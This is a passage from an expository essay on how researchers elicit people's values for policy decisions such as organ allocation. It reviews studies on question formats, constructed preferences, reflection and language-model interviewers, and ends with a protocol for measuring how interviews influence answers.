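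| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Miles each heart travels | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The interface also converted these rates into numbers of people. Choosing B here means 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year and 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas.

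Partly out of necessity, the study assumes that each person's utility function is linear, so a policy's score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we know only that people never prefer less of a good thing, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

Their algorithm first applies the halving idea to six weights at once. If Maria prefers B to A, the software discards every set of weights that scores A higher, then chooses the next pair to split the remaining weights near the middle. This works fast at first but can stall when the remaining region is small, so the algorithm switches to a second phase after at most 30 questions. This phase starts with a grid of millions of outcome profiles, treated as arrows of equal length. If Maria's utility is linear, her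 favourite arrow points in the same direction as her weights, so finding her favourite profile amounts to finding her weights. She sorts small random samples of profiles by comparing pairs, and after each round the software discards profiles that can no longer be her favourite.

The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 queries, with an average of 39.8. Each then judged ten random pairs as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the 12 that people marked as too close to call. The paper also reports 93.6%, but only by counting errors smaller than 0.1 in utility as correct, which is generous. With the average weights, B's utility in the table is only about 0.08 higher than A's. If a model predicted B and the respondent chose A, the prediction would still count as correct, despite the 692 deaths.

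Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights into one objective and trained a policy to maximise it, using US records from January to March 2019. They then simulated the rest of that year under four policies. The "greedy" policy gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, without using the elicited weights. The "perfect foresight" policy uses data on every future donor and patient, so no real policy could match it.

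| | Current US policy | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
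| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The headline rise from 0.66 to 0.95 compares ratios of utilities, which depend on where the scale starts, and that starting point is arbitrary. A sounder measure is how much of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight each alternative closes. The optimised policy closes (0.441 − 0.308) / (0.466 − 0.308), or 84%, while the greedy policy closes 77% without using anybody's answers. About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's improvement comes from life years gained, which both policies raise, so eliciting the other weights added rather little to the total score. Eliciting them did change who benefits, since patients from disadvantaged areas get transplants noticeably more often under the optimised policy than under the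 greedy one.

Even the gain in life years may be overstated. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation relies on statistical predictions. A policy that picks patients with high predicted gains will also tend to pick those whose gains the model overestimates, and if the simulation scores the policy using similar predictions, it will overstate the policy's benefit.

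The 26 respondents came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight queries. The weights therefore show that the method can work with patient, highly educated people, but they provide little evidence of what Americans want from heart allocation.

A deeper objection is that people may hold values about how the system treats each individual, which totals cannot show. Two policies could have identical results on all six measures even though only one moves patients with criminal records down the list, and the study's utility function would have to give them the same score. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed people about kidney allocation and found that many would object to one policy or the other. Some wanted serious crimes to count against a patient,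 while others thought it unfair to consider them at all. Some were also reluctant to hold obesity against a patient who could not control it, even when they thought it affected the transplant's success. Keswani and colleagues note that concern for benefit or urgency fits easily into a sum of expected outcomes, but that blame for past conduct and fairness towards the individual fit much less well.

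The two transplant rates for disadvantaged groups already capture part of what people mean by fairness, and a researcher can add more totals, such as the number of patients the policy passes over after a five-year wait. But someone who thinks it wrong to penalise a patient for an old conviction probably doesn't think shorter flights would make it acceptable. Values differ from most preferences in this respect. Maria cares which films a streaming service shows her, but she has no view on whether it treated the other films fairly.

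It makes sense to ask both kinds of question. Outcome comparisons are better for weighing the system's goals, because they show respondents consequences that no single case reveals. Cases are better for finding limits on how the system may pursue those goals. The researcher can also show respondents individual decisions that the finished policy would make. This matters especially when the policy is a neural network, as in the heart study, because nobody can tell from six weights how it would treat individuals.

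### Forced choice or an option to treat people equally

Respondents in the heart study could say a pair was too close to call, but they did so in only 12 of the 260 test queries. A third option can still matter, because it can also express a value of its own.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) is the best-known study that left such an option out. Visitors to a website decided which group should die when a self-driving car was about to crash and could not save everyone. Over 2.3 million people made about 40 million of these decisions. The scenes varied on nine dimensions: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, people crossing legally or illegally, high or low social status, fit or unfit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car swerved or stayed on course.

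The scenes varied several dimensions at once, so the team used conjoint analysis, a market research technique, to separate their effects. For each dimension, it calculates how much more likely people were to spare characters with one attribute than with its opposite, averaged over the scenes' other features. People strongly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. They also favoured people of higher status and, more weakly, women and fit people.

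Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, replied that the format made this result almost inevitable, because nobody can answer that the car should ignore gender if each question asks whom to kill. They tested this with 2,352 people in the US and UK, asking about one dimension at a time. About half had to say which group the car should save. The others could also choose to "treat the lives" of both groups equally.

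With two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, and the pattern across dimensions closely matched the original experiment. With three options, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people rather than fewer.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had contributed to the result, since the first two options mention killing and the third does not. The same policy sounds much worse when described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection with a second study of 843 people, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%)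 and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording mattered, although it did not produce the main result.

The reply also contains unpublished data from the original website. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with one slider per dimension, each preset to an estimate of their preference, and move any they disagreed with. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equality for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving. For age, most still favoured the young. The choices and sliders conflicted most clearly on status, where users had favoured people of higher status in their choices but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

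The two teams therefore agree about gender, fitness and status more than their exchange suggests. A question in which only gender differs can't measure how strongly people prefer to save women, so the 87.7% isn't evidence of a strong preference. If nearly everyone leans slightly towards women, nearly everyone will pick them, even if other considerations would easily outweigh gender in a scene where more than gender differs. The teams' main disagreement is about age. Differences between the samples might explain some of it, since Bigman and Gray recruited people to resemble the national population and the Moral Machine attracted whoever wanted to play, but no study has separated the effect of the samples from that of the question formats.

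In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked about a whole policy instead of single decisions. The 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. People may thus favour a group when they have to pick and still object to a machine that acts on that preference, much as Maria might object to a pattern in her own fifty answers.

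None of this requires a new kind of model. Any standard model can represent a person who wants the car to ignore gender by giving gender a weight of zero in her utility function. As the reply points out, she could even express this view in the original experiment by deciding each scene on other grounds. But the forced question fails when gender is the only difference, because she has to choose a group and the software records a preference she would never put into a rule.

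For a study of organ allocation, "treat both equally" would be a poor third option, since only one patient can have the kidney. "Ignore whether they have dependants" tells respondents what would actually happen, and the option should state its cost as plainly as the others do. Giving a random part of the sample the two-option version shows how much the format matters. (Someone who refuses to choose, or can't decide, is saying something different again and needs a separate option.)

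### Numbers or comparisons

Asking people directly how much worse one outcome is than another is faster than having them make fifty comparisons, but their answers may depend on a number in the question. Suppose a researcher tells people the dollar value of a death in a car crash and asks them to value a death caused by alcohol as a multiple of it. Half see a dollar figure 100 times as large as the other half do, yet both groups give a multiple of about 0.9, so the dollar values they imply for the alcohol-caused death differ by a factor of about 100.

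If these people had a dollar value for such a death in mind, the larger standard would cut their ratio from 0.9 to 0.009. Their ratio stays at 0.9 instead, so the dollar value of the same death rises a hundredfold with the standard. Answers like these would suggest that people have a fairly firm sense of how the two deaths compare, but not of what either is worth in money. An analyst who saw only one version of the questionnaire would have a neat set of dollar values and no sign that their scale came from the questionnaire.

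People can rank two options one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they say what they would pay for each. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference Reversals and the Measurement of Environmental Values*, compared improvements in consumer goods with improvements in air quality. People tended to favour cleaner air when choosing, but to offer more money for the better consumer goods. One plausible reason is that people have bought cameras and computers and know roughly what an upgrade costs, but have no such experience of buying cleaner air. Choosing between the two may instead lead them to think about which improvement matters more.

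In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade went further, arguing that when people state how much they would pay for a public good, they are mostly expressing an attitude, a feeling of some strength for or against something, on a scale that happens to be in dollars. This explains why the order of the answers can be sensible while the amounts are arbitrary. It also predicts that the amounts will depend on how strongly people feel about an issue and hardly at all on how much of the good is offered. The amounts would then be useless for calculating how much clean air to provide, but they might still be reasonable evidence of what people care about.

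Ordinary preferences also depend on how the question is asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the second bet. Values and preferences differ here in degree, because people who buy things regularly can correct their guesses against market prices, while most moral questions have no market.

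For moral questions, comparisons are usually the safer choice. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, many participants said that giving each feature a weight came closest to how they decided, but when asked for the weights, they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. Comparisons aren't neutral either, since the air-quality reversal shows that choice and payment differ but not which is right. If a study needs numbers, it should vary the standard between respondents to check whether their values just follow it. It should also ask for trade-offs between things respondents can picture, such as how many extra years on the waiting list would offset one fewer year of life gained.

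### Choices or reasons

Asking people to explain themselves might bring up considerations that the researcher never thought to vary, and language models have made it cheap to interview thousands of people.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their version generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model, GPT-4, uses the conversation so far to write a question meant to be as informative as possible. One version generates test cases for the person to judge, another generates yes-or-no questions and another generates open questions. The interview ends after five minutes, and the person then judges a set of new cases. GPT-4 uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the person said yes to each one. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

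Li and colleagues tried this on three tasks with 388 people. The model had to predict which articles a person would want to read, which strings they would accept as email addresses, and when they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph describing their views, and some in the article task rated examples instead.

GPT-4 predicted better on all three tasks after an interview than with no information about the person, though for email addresses only the invented test cases made a significant difference. Interviews also significantly outperformed the other methods for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question. The 2025 conference version likewise reports that GATE outperformed existing methods on those two tasks and matched them on moral reasoning.

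These results do not establish that interviews work for tastes and fail for values. Only about 30 people used each method on the bread question, and yes-or-no interviews did somewhat better than written paragraphs, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference. A narrow question about bread is also easy to cover in a paragraph, whereas few people can list everything they might like to read. GPT-4 is also an old model now. There is more cause for concern about morality in another of the paper's results. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people in place of real respondents, it imitated human answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question.

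The transcripts show that free text can reveal factors a survey leaves out. One participant would steal bread to feed a family but thought it wrong to steal the same loaf to get back at a corporation. A survey that varied only the thief's hunger and the shop's size would have missed the motive. The paper also shows why researchers shouldn't take stated rules at face value. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Moral rules that people state in the abstract probably have similar gaps, so a study that collects them should test them on specific cases.

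An interviewer that talks to people about morality might change their minds. Li and colleagues compared the judgments of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. But they compared the proportion of each group that said yes, so they would have missed individual shifts that cancelled out. Their interviews were also meant only to predict answers, unlike interviews designed to extract the values behind them.

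Reasons are also useful for checking whether the response model has the right form. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024, asking each to imagine advising a hospital committee on who should get kidneys. Participants first said which features of a patient should matter. They then chose between the patients in three pairs, talking through their reasoning. The patients differed in years of life to be gained, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers built the first pair from features the participant had called relevant, and took the other two from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these two pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

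Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a simple weight can't express. Several counted dependants as a yes-or-no matter, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Some ignored differences they considered small, such as two years of waiting time. Others made the weight of one feature depend on another, counting dependants only if the patient or the dependants were young. Some compared patients on the feature they cared about most and looked at the next one only if the patients were close on the first.

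A linear model can go badly wrong here. Suppose Maria adds 0.6 to a patient's utility if the patient has any dependants, however many. A patient with one dependant then gets 0.6 more than a patient with none, but a patient with three gets no more than a patient with one. A model with a fixed weight per dependant can't reproduce both results. If the weight is 0.6, the model gets the first comparison right but gives the patient with three dependants an advantage of 1.2 over the patient with one. At 0.10 per year of life, that advantage would cancel out twelve extra years of life for the patient with one dependant.

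The problem is fairly simple to fix once the researcher knows about it. Replacing the number of dependants with a feature that is 1 if there are any and 0 otherwise makes the linear model correct again, and an extra term can represent a feature that counts only for young patients. But the choices alone may not show which terms to add, particularly with only forty answers per person, and it is much easier to ask the participants directly.

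Interview participants also gave weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some thought waiting time mattered because it signals urgency, others because it measures how long a patient has suffered on dialysis, and others because it is fair to serve people in turn. The first reason would not favor a patient who has waited eight years in stable health, but the other two would. The researchers may also have influenced some answers by telling participants that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four participants then decided that waiting time matters only within that range.

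The heart study seems to show the opposite. Its respondents could explain their choices in writing, and 13 of the 26 did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the earlier answers, and asked them to predict the ten test answers. The linear utility functions predicted 82.3% of this group's answers correctly, and the best language model predicted 79.2%. All three language models did better when they also received the linear model's weights and prediction, but they remained less accurate than the linear model.

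This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because thirteen people answering ten test queries each gives 130 answers, and the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four of them. One of the three models is also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. The result shows that a free-text explanation doesn't automatically improve predictions, but it doesn't show that people think in weighted sums.

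The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Keswani and colleagues asked about individual patients, who either have children or don't, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues asked about averages over thousands of patients, which have no yes-or-no features of that kind and in which a slightly higher survival rate is always slightly better. A weighted sum may therefore be a good model of how people judge a system's results but a poor model of how they choose between patients. No study has tested both kinds of questions on the same people. We also can't tell from the interviews how often a linear model would have mispredicted a participant's choices, because nobody fitted one, and three choices per person would have been far too few to do so.

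A model that correctly predicts four out of five answers may still be missing a consideration that matters in the fifth. If Maria's fitted weights favour patient B and she picks A, the software will treat her answer as error or adjust the weights slightly. If she explains that B's only dependant is an adult with a job, the researcher learns which feature the model lacks.

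## Helping people reflect without steering them

Maria may have had no view about adult dependants until somebody asked her to explain her choice. If so, the interview helped create the standard that the researcher recorded as hers. More time and more to think about might give her a better answer, but she might also end up with the interviewer's answer in her own words. An interviewer steers Maria if her answer changes because of something she wouldn't accept as a reason, such as which of two arguments she heard first, or never hearing the other side's case.

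### Answers that take shape during the interview

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) argued in *Knowing What You Want* that when people don't know what they want, their values are "labile", meaning easily changed, and the questions may shape the answers. Researchers who study values have often assumed instead that careful questions bring out opinions people already hold. A confusing question adds random error, and a question that hints at the right answer adds systematic error. A question can also make people sound surer and more extreme than they are, by suggesting that they ought to have a clear opinion. The response models used with pairwise comparisons allow only for the random error.

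This idea grew into the theory of *constructed preference*, a preference that someone forms while answering rather than recalls from memory. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. In one experiment he describes, people faced a moral trade-off between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who choose look for a reason they can defend, and saving more lives is an excellent one, while people who fill in a number have to think about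 amounts. As with the air-quality reversal, the experiment doesn't show which group gave its real view, or whether either group had one.

In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff described a range of assumptions that researchers make about the values people already hold. At one end, people have fully articulated values, with a settled answer to whatever the researcher asks. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive an answer to each specific question from them. He expected people to have articulated values on issues that are familiar, widely discussed and simple in their consequences. A researcher who wrongly assumes that people have settled answers will read too much into an improvised one, while a researcher who wrongly assumes that they have only basic values may give unneeded help to someone who had already made up her mind.

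Maria is probably near the first end for films and nearer the second for kidneys, though she already has some views about kidneys. *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* notes that researchers often regard core values as relatively stable, but that the trade-offs between them are often ill-defined. Maria may have been sure for years that both extra life and fair waiting matter, and still have had no idea how many years of one are worth a year of the other. The weight of 0.20 on waiting in her fitted utility function could then be something she worked out around the tenth question.

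In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued that people don't hold dollar values for environmental damage until someone asks for them. As evidence, they cited the hundredfold gap in the dollar values people implied for a death caused by alcohol. They concluded that designers of surveys that put a money value on environmental damage should act as architects, who help people build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists, who carefully uncover what is already there.

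The comparison to an architect makes the researcher's influence clear, but an architect can also talk a client into a house she didn't want. Slovic reports a similar worry about medicine from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that a doctor explaining the options is helping to construct the patient's preferences. MacLean thought the doctor should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for how.

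### Why construction is a bigger problem for values

People construct ordinary preferences as well as values, so the two differ in degree, and much of the difference comes from practice. Economists tried for years to eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. According to Slovic, they finally succeeded in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Most people have never decided who should receive an organ, and they lose nothing if they contradict themselves in a survey about it.

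The other part of the difference is authority. If Maria thinks for ten minutes and switches from the thriller to a comedy, hardly anyone would say that the comedy is now her true preference and the thriller was a mistake. But if she switches from patient A to patient B after the same amount of thought, many people would say that the second verdict is more truly her view. Philosophers have offered two main explanations of why the second verdict should have more authority.

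John Rawls described a method of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about cases that she made calmly and with no stake in the result, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other until they fit together. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Suppose Maria holds that a kidney should go where it adds the most years of life. She then realises that this would put people with some lifelong disabilities near the bottom of the list, because they tend to die younger. Having tested her principle against this case, she can accept the result or decide that extra years don't matter once each patient would gain at least ten.

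On *ideal-advisor* accounts, the authority comes from a better-informed version of the same person. Peter Railton argued in the 1980s, roughly, that what is good for someone is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full information and reasoned without error. Harsanyi's informed preferences are closely related. On these accounts, reflection matters because it makes Maria a little more like her ideal advisor, who knows what five years of dialysis are like.

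Both accounts face the objection that a person may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. Maria resolved her conflict by changing the principle, but she could have kept the principle and given up her discomfort, which would have been just as coherent. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium might only rearrange a person's prejudices. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem for ideal advisors. Someone who has to learn what many different lives are like must learn it in some order, and the earlier experiences may affect how they see the later ones, so one person could have several ideal advisors who disagree.

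A defender can reply that some disagreement at the end is harmless. Slovic thinks that quite different justifications for a medical decision could be equally legitimate if the patient has derived them thoughtfully. That is fine when a patient is choosing her own treatment, but harder to accept for a policy on allocating kidneys, because whoever designed the interview would have influenced who gets one. The objection doesn't show that reflection is worthless, but it does mean that an answer has more authority if people reach it by several routes, which researchers can test.

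### Breaking the problem up and pointing out inconsistencies

Gregory and colleagues recommend *multiattribute utility theory*, a method from decision analysis that splits a hard judgment into easier ones. Suppose a factory has polluted a lake. Groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover the full range of views, list what they care about, such as the beauty of the shore, genetic diversity and fishing jobs. Experts supply the facts about the damage, so participants don't need to understand fish biology to express their values. The groups then score each kind of damage from 0 to 100 over a stated range and say how much each range matters relative to the others. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and checks how sensitive the total is to the weights.

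The case for this method rests on evidence that when people judge something complicated as a whole, they simplify it without noticing and use fewer considerations than they say they do. The drawback is a smaller sample. Gregory and colleagues expected to work with fewer than 100 people, where an ordinary survey would include hundreds or thousands.

The analyst checks the answers for consistency throughout. Suppose Maria says that going from worst to best on years of life matters twice as much as going from worst to best on waiting, and that waiting matters four times as much as dependants. Years of life should then matter eight times as much as dependants, but when the analyst asks her directly, she says three times. At least one of her three answers has to change, and the table shows what happens if she changes only one.

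| Answer Maria changes | Years : waiting : dependants | Largest share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years against dependants, from 3 times to 8 | 8 : 4 : 1 | Years, 62% |
| Waiting against dependants, from 4 times to 1.5 | 3 : 1.5 : 1 | Years, 55% |
| Years against waiting, from 2 times to 0.75 | 3 : 4 : 1 | Waiting, 50% |

Each of the three repairs would make Maria's answers consistent, but one would reverse her main priority. Pointing out the conflict is therefore fairly safe, but how the analyst does it matters a great deal. Asking "You said twice as much earlier, are you sure?" invites Maria to change that answer and leave the others alone. It would be better to show her all three answers, say that they are inconsistent, and let her decide which to give up.

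Another part of the proposal transfers badly. When groups reach different totals, Gregory and colleagues suggest asking each group whether it would accept small changes that bring its total closer to the others. This makes sense when a court needs one figure for damages, but in a study of what people value, it would remove some of the disagreement the study is meant to measure.

*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) describes two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy, held with selected members of the West German public. The forums combined group discussion with the kind of scoring just described. Participants' intuitive views of the policies conflicted substantially with the views their own scores implied. They were comfortable with the procedure and keen to resolve the conflicts, and they did so, moving towards more moderate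 policies in the process.

A long list of objectives could make people more moderate by itself, so this result isn't clear evidence that reflection does. Suppose one energy policy scores 100 on safety and 10 on cost, and a compromise scores 70 and 60. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on safety gets totals of 91 and 69 and prefers the first policy. If the form leads him to give cost half the weight, the totals become 55 and 65 and he prefers the compromise. He may have remembered something he cares about, or he may only have been responding to the way the form lists the objectives. A comparison group given a differently organised list would help to distinguish these explanations. Keeney and colleagues also found the forums expensive and slow, and thought them better suited to small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholder representatives than to large representative samples.

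Some values are also hard to score on a scale. Satterfield's *In Search of Value Literacy* (2001) argues that a flat question-and-answer format is poorly suited to ethical views of the environment. Tasks built on stories and images helped participants express a broader range of values, including ones unrelated to cost or usefulness. These tasks worked best when the material was emotionally subtle and uncontroversial, so opening a survey on organ donation with a photograph of a child may be a mistake.

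### Values clarification in medicine

Medicine has the best experimental evidence on whether structured reflection helps. When the right treatment depends on what matters to the patient, clinics may offer a decision aid, such as a booklet or website that explains the options. Many of these include an exercise for *values clarification*, or sorting out what matters to someone in a particular health decision. An explicit exercise asks the patient to do something, such as rate how much she fears each side effect, while an implicit one only encourages her to think.

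*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles reporting randomised trials of 43 such methods. Explicit exercises reduced the share of patients whose choices conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), compared with implicit methods or other control conditions. Decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain and torn people feel, fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Both effects are small. In some analyses, results varied a lot between trials, so a particular exercise might do much better or worse than the average.

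Multicriteria decision analysis produced more choices that matched patients' stated values than the other types of exercise did. In this method, a model uses the patient's ratings to calculate how well each option fits them. The obvious explanation is that people followed the calculation. A patient may be grateful for that, but the match shows only that her choice was consistent with her ratings. The exercise itself could have put those ratings into her head, so they may not capture her values well.

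Feeling clear about your values is different from making choices that match them. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that tailors each question to the patient's earlier answers. It improved the match between values and choices, but patients didn't feel clearer about their values or less conflicted about the decision. A study that measured only whether patients felt the exercise helped them work out what they think would have missed this benefit, and could also report a benefit that isn't there.

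The review by Witteman and colleagues lists the standard gamble and choices between described options among its clarification methods. Designers of decision aids now build choice experiments into them, as *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* documents. Questions that one field uses to measure what people want are therefore used in another to help people find out what they want. Anyone who puts fifty comparisons to Maria is doing both, even if the study plan doesn't mention reflection, and her last ten answers may come from a more settled view than her first ten. Fitting one set of weights to all fifty answers hides any such change. Comparing the weights from the first and second halves, with the pairs in random order, will show whether it occurred.

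### Dialogue with a language model

A language model can run this sort of conversation with far more people than a decision analyst could. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system meant to help people form their views as well as report them. They wanted to train an AI agent on one person's idea of good behaviour instead of an average over everybody's.

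The system first sorts examples of the agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the participant a typical one from each. She says whether the agent behaved well, and why. The language model then suggests which features she seems to be using and lists others she might consider, and she explains why each does or doesn't matter to her. If this changes her mind, she goes through the examples again. Once her view has settled, the model estimates the probability *p* that she would approve of each new example, and asks her about the one with the most uncertain estimate. With only two possible verdicts, the uncertainty is 1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*)|, which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.2 when *p* is 0.9. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to judge examples she hasn't seen.

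In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched an agent collect apples in a small grid of orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested how well several methods predicted the labels not used for training. One comparison method gave a language model examples selected in the same way and the person's explanations of them, but left out the reflective dialogue. The others were small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person.

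| Method | Respectful behaviour, 21 people | Car dilemmas, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The first study used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for "respectful" and "disrespectful", so guessing gives about 50% in both columns.)

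Dialogue improved the language model's predictions in both studies, by 9 points in the first (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). It was most useful for respect, a word that people understood very differently. Participants used 12 features in total, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. On the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, the best of the simple networks clearly outperformed the dialogue. Blair and colleagues stress that their system needs only four to six examples from each person, while the networks had 30 labels. But the dialogue about cars took 18 and a half minutes on average, and 30 labels would take about seven at the pace people labelled scenarios. The language model was GPT-3.5, though, and a current one would probably make better use of the same conversation.

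The design can't show whether the dialogue uncovered people's standards or changed them. Participants labelled the scenarios only after talking to the system, and both language-model methods had to predict those labels. If the dialogue persuaded someone that collecting rubbish is a mark of respect, both the conversation and her labels would reflect that idea, and the method with access to the conversation would score higher. Some such persuasion seems to have happened. In interviews, people said their definitions of respect grew more complex as they went along, and the paper names five of the 21 participants as having reconsidered because of the suggested alternatives.

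That may be reflection working as it should. A participant who had never thought about rubbish, and finds on reflection that it matters, has learned something about her own standards. But the language model selected which alternatives to mention. If it tends to mention the same ones to everybody, thousands of people could drift in the same direction, and each transcript would still read like a thoughtful person making up her own mind. Blair and colleagues could have checked for this by having participants label some scenarios before the dialogue, and by giving a random half of the participants different alternatives.

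### How reflection can mislead

Asking people to confirm and explain their answers can be a weak safeguard, as an experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) shows. They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. When a participant turned the page, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath, next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism now appeared to have agreed that this should be forbidden. The researchers then asked participants to explain their ratings.

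Most participants (69%) failed to detect at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. It doesn't prove that people have no moral views, since some participants may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time or felt awkward about contradicting the interviewer, and a single rating isn't a lasting commitment. But it does undermine the common practice of checking a summary of someone's values by asking them to approve it. A language model could sum up Maria's values wrongly, and she might still approve the summary and defend it fluently, so her approval is weak evidence that the summary is right.

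Training in moral reasoning may not protect people from order effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities well-known hypothetical cases in varying orders. In some cases, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it or by pushing a man into its path, but one other person will die. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This raises a concern about reflective equilibrium, because it suggests that people may fit their principles to whichever judgment they happened to make first.

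In a second paper (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This reduced neither order effects nor wording effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable opinion about it before the study, were no less susceptible. The cases are unusual, and a short pause in an online questionnaire allows much less reflection than an afternoon of discussion with people who disagree. Still, asking people to think carefully before answering is the easiest way to encourage reflection in a survey and probably the most common, and the evidence gives little reason to trust it.

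### A protocol for measuring the influence of reflection

No interview can avoid influencing people who are still working out their answers, so a study has to measure how much its own choices affect those answers. To see where influence is likely to come in, it helps to divide the task into four parts, as Fischhoff (2006) does in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*: specifying the question, understanding its terms, deriving a specific value from more basic ones, and expressing that value publicly. Explaining what dialysis involves is part of understanding the terms, where the main danger is getting facts wrong or leaving some out. Suggesting what Maria might care about is part of deriving a value, where steering is hardest to see.

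A researcher can build the measurement into an ordinary study as follows.

1. Record people's answers to a set of cases before offering any help, and keep them. Leave a random quarter of the sample out of this step, because people who have already given an answer may feel bound to stick to it.
2. Write the arguments for each side and have people who hold that view check that the wording is fair to it.
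3. Assign the order of the arguments at random, and also vary which arguments people see. With a language model as interviewer, vary the model and its instructions too.
4. Give a further random group an unrelated task of the same length. Some people change their answers with no intervention at all, and this group shows how many.
5. Repeat the original cases afterwards, mixed with new ones, and ask anyone who changed an answer what changed their mind.
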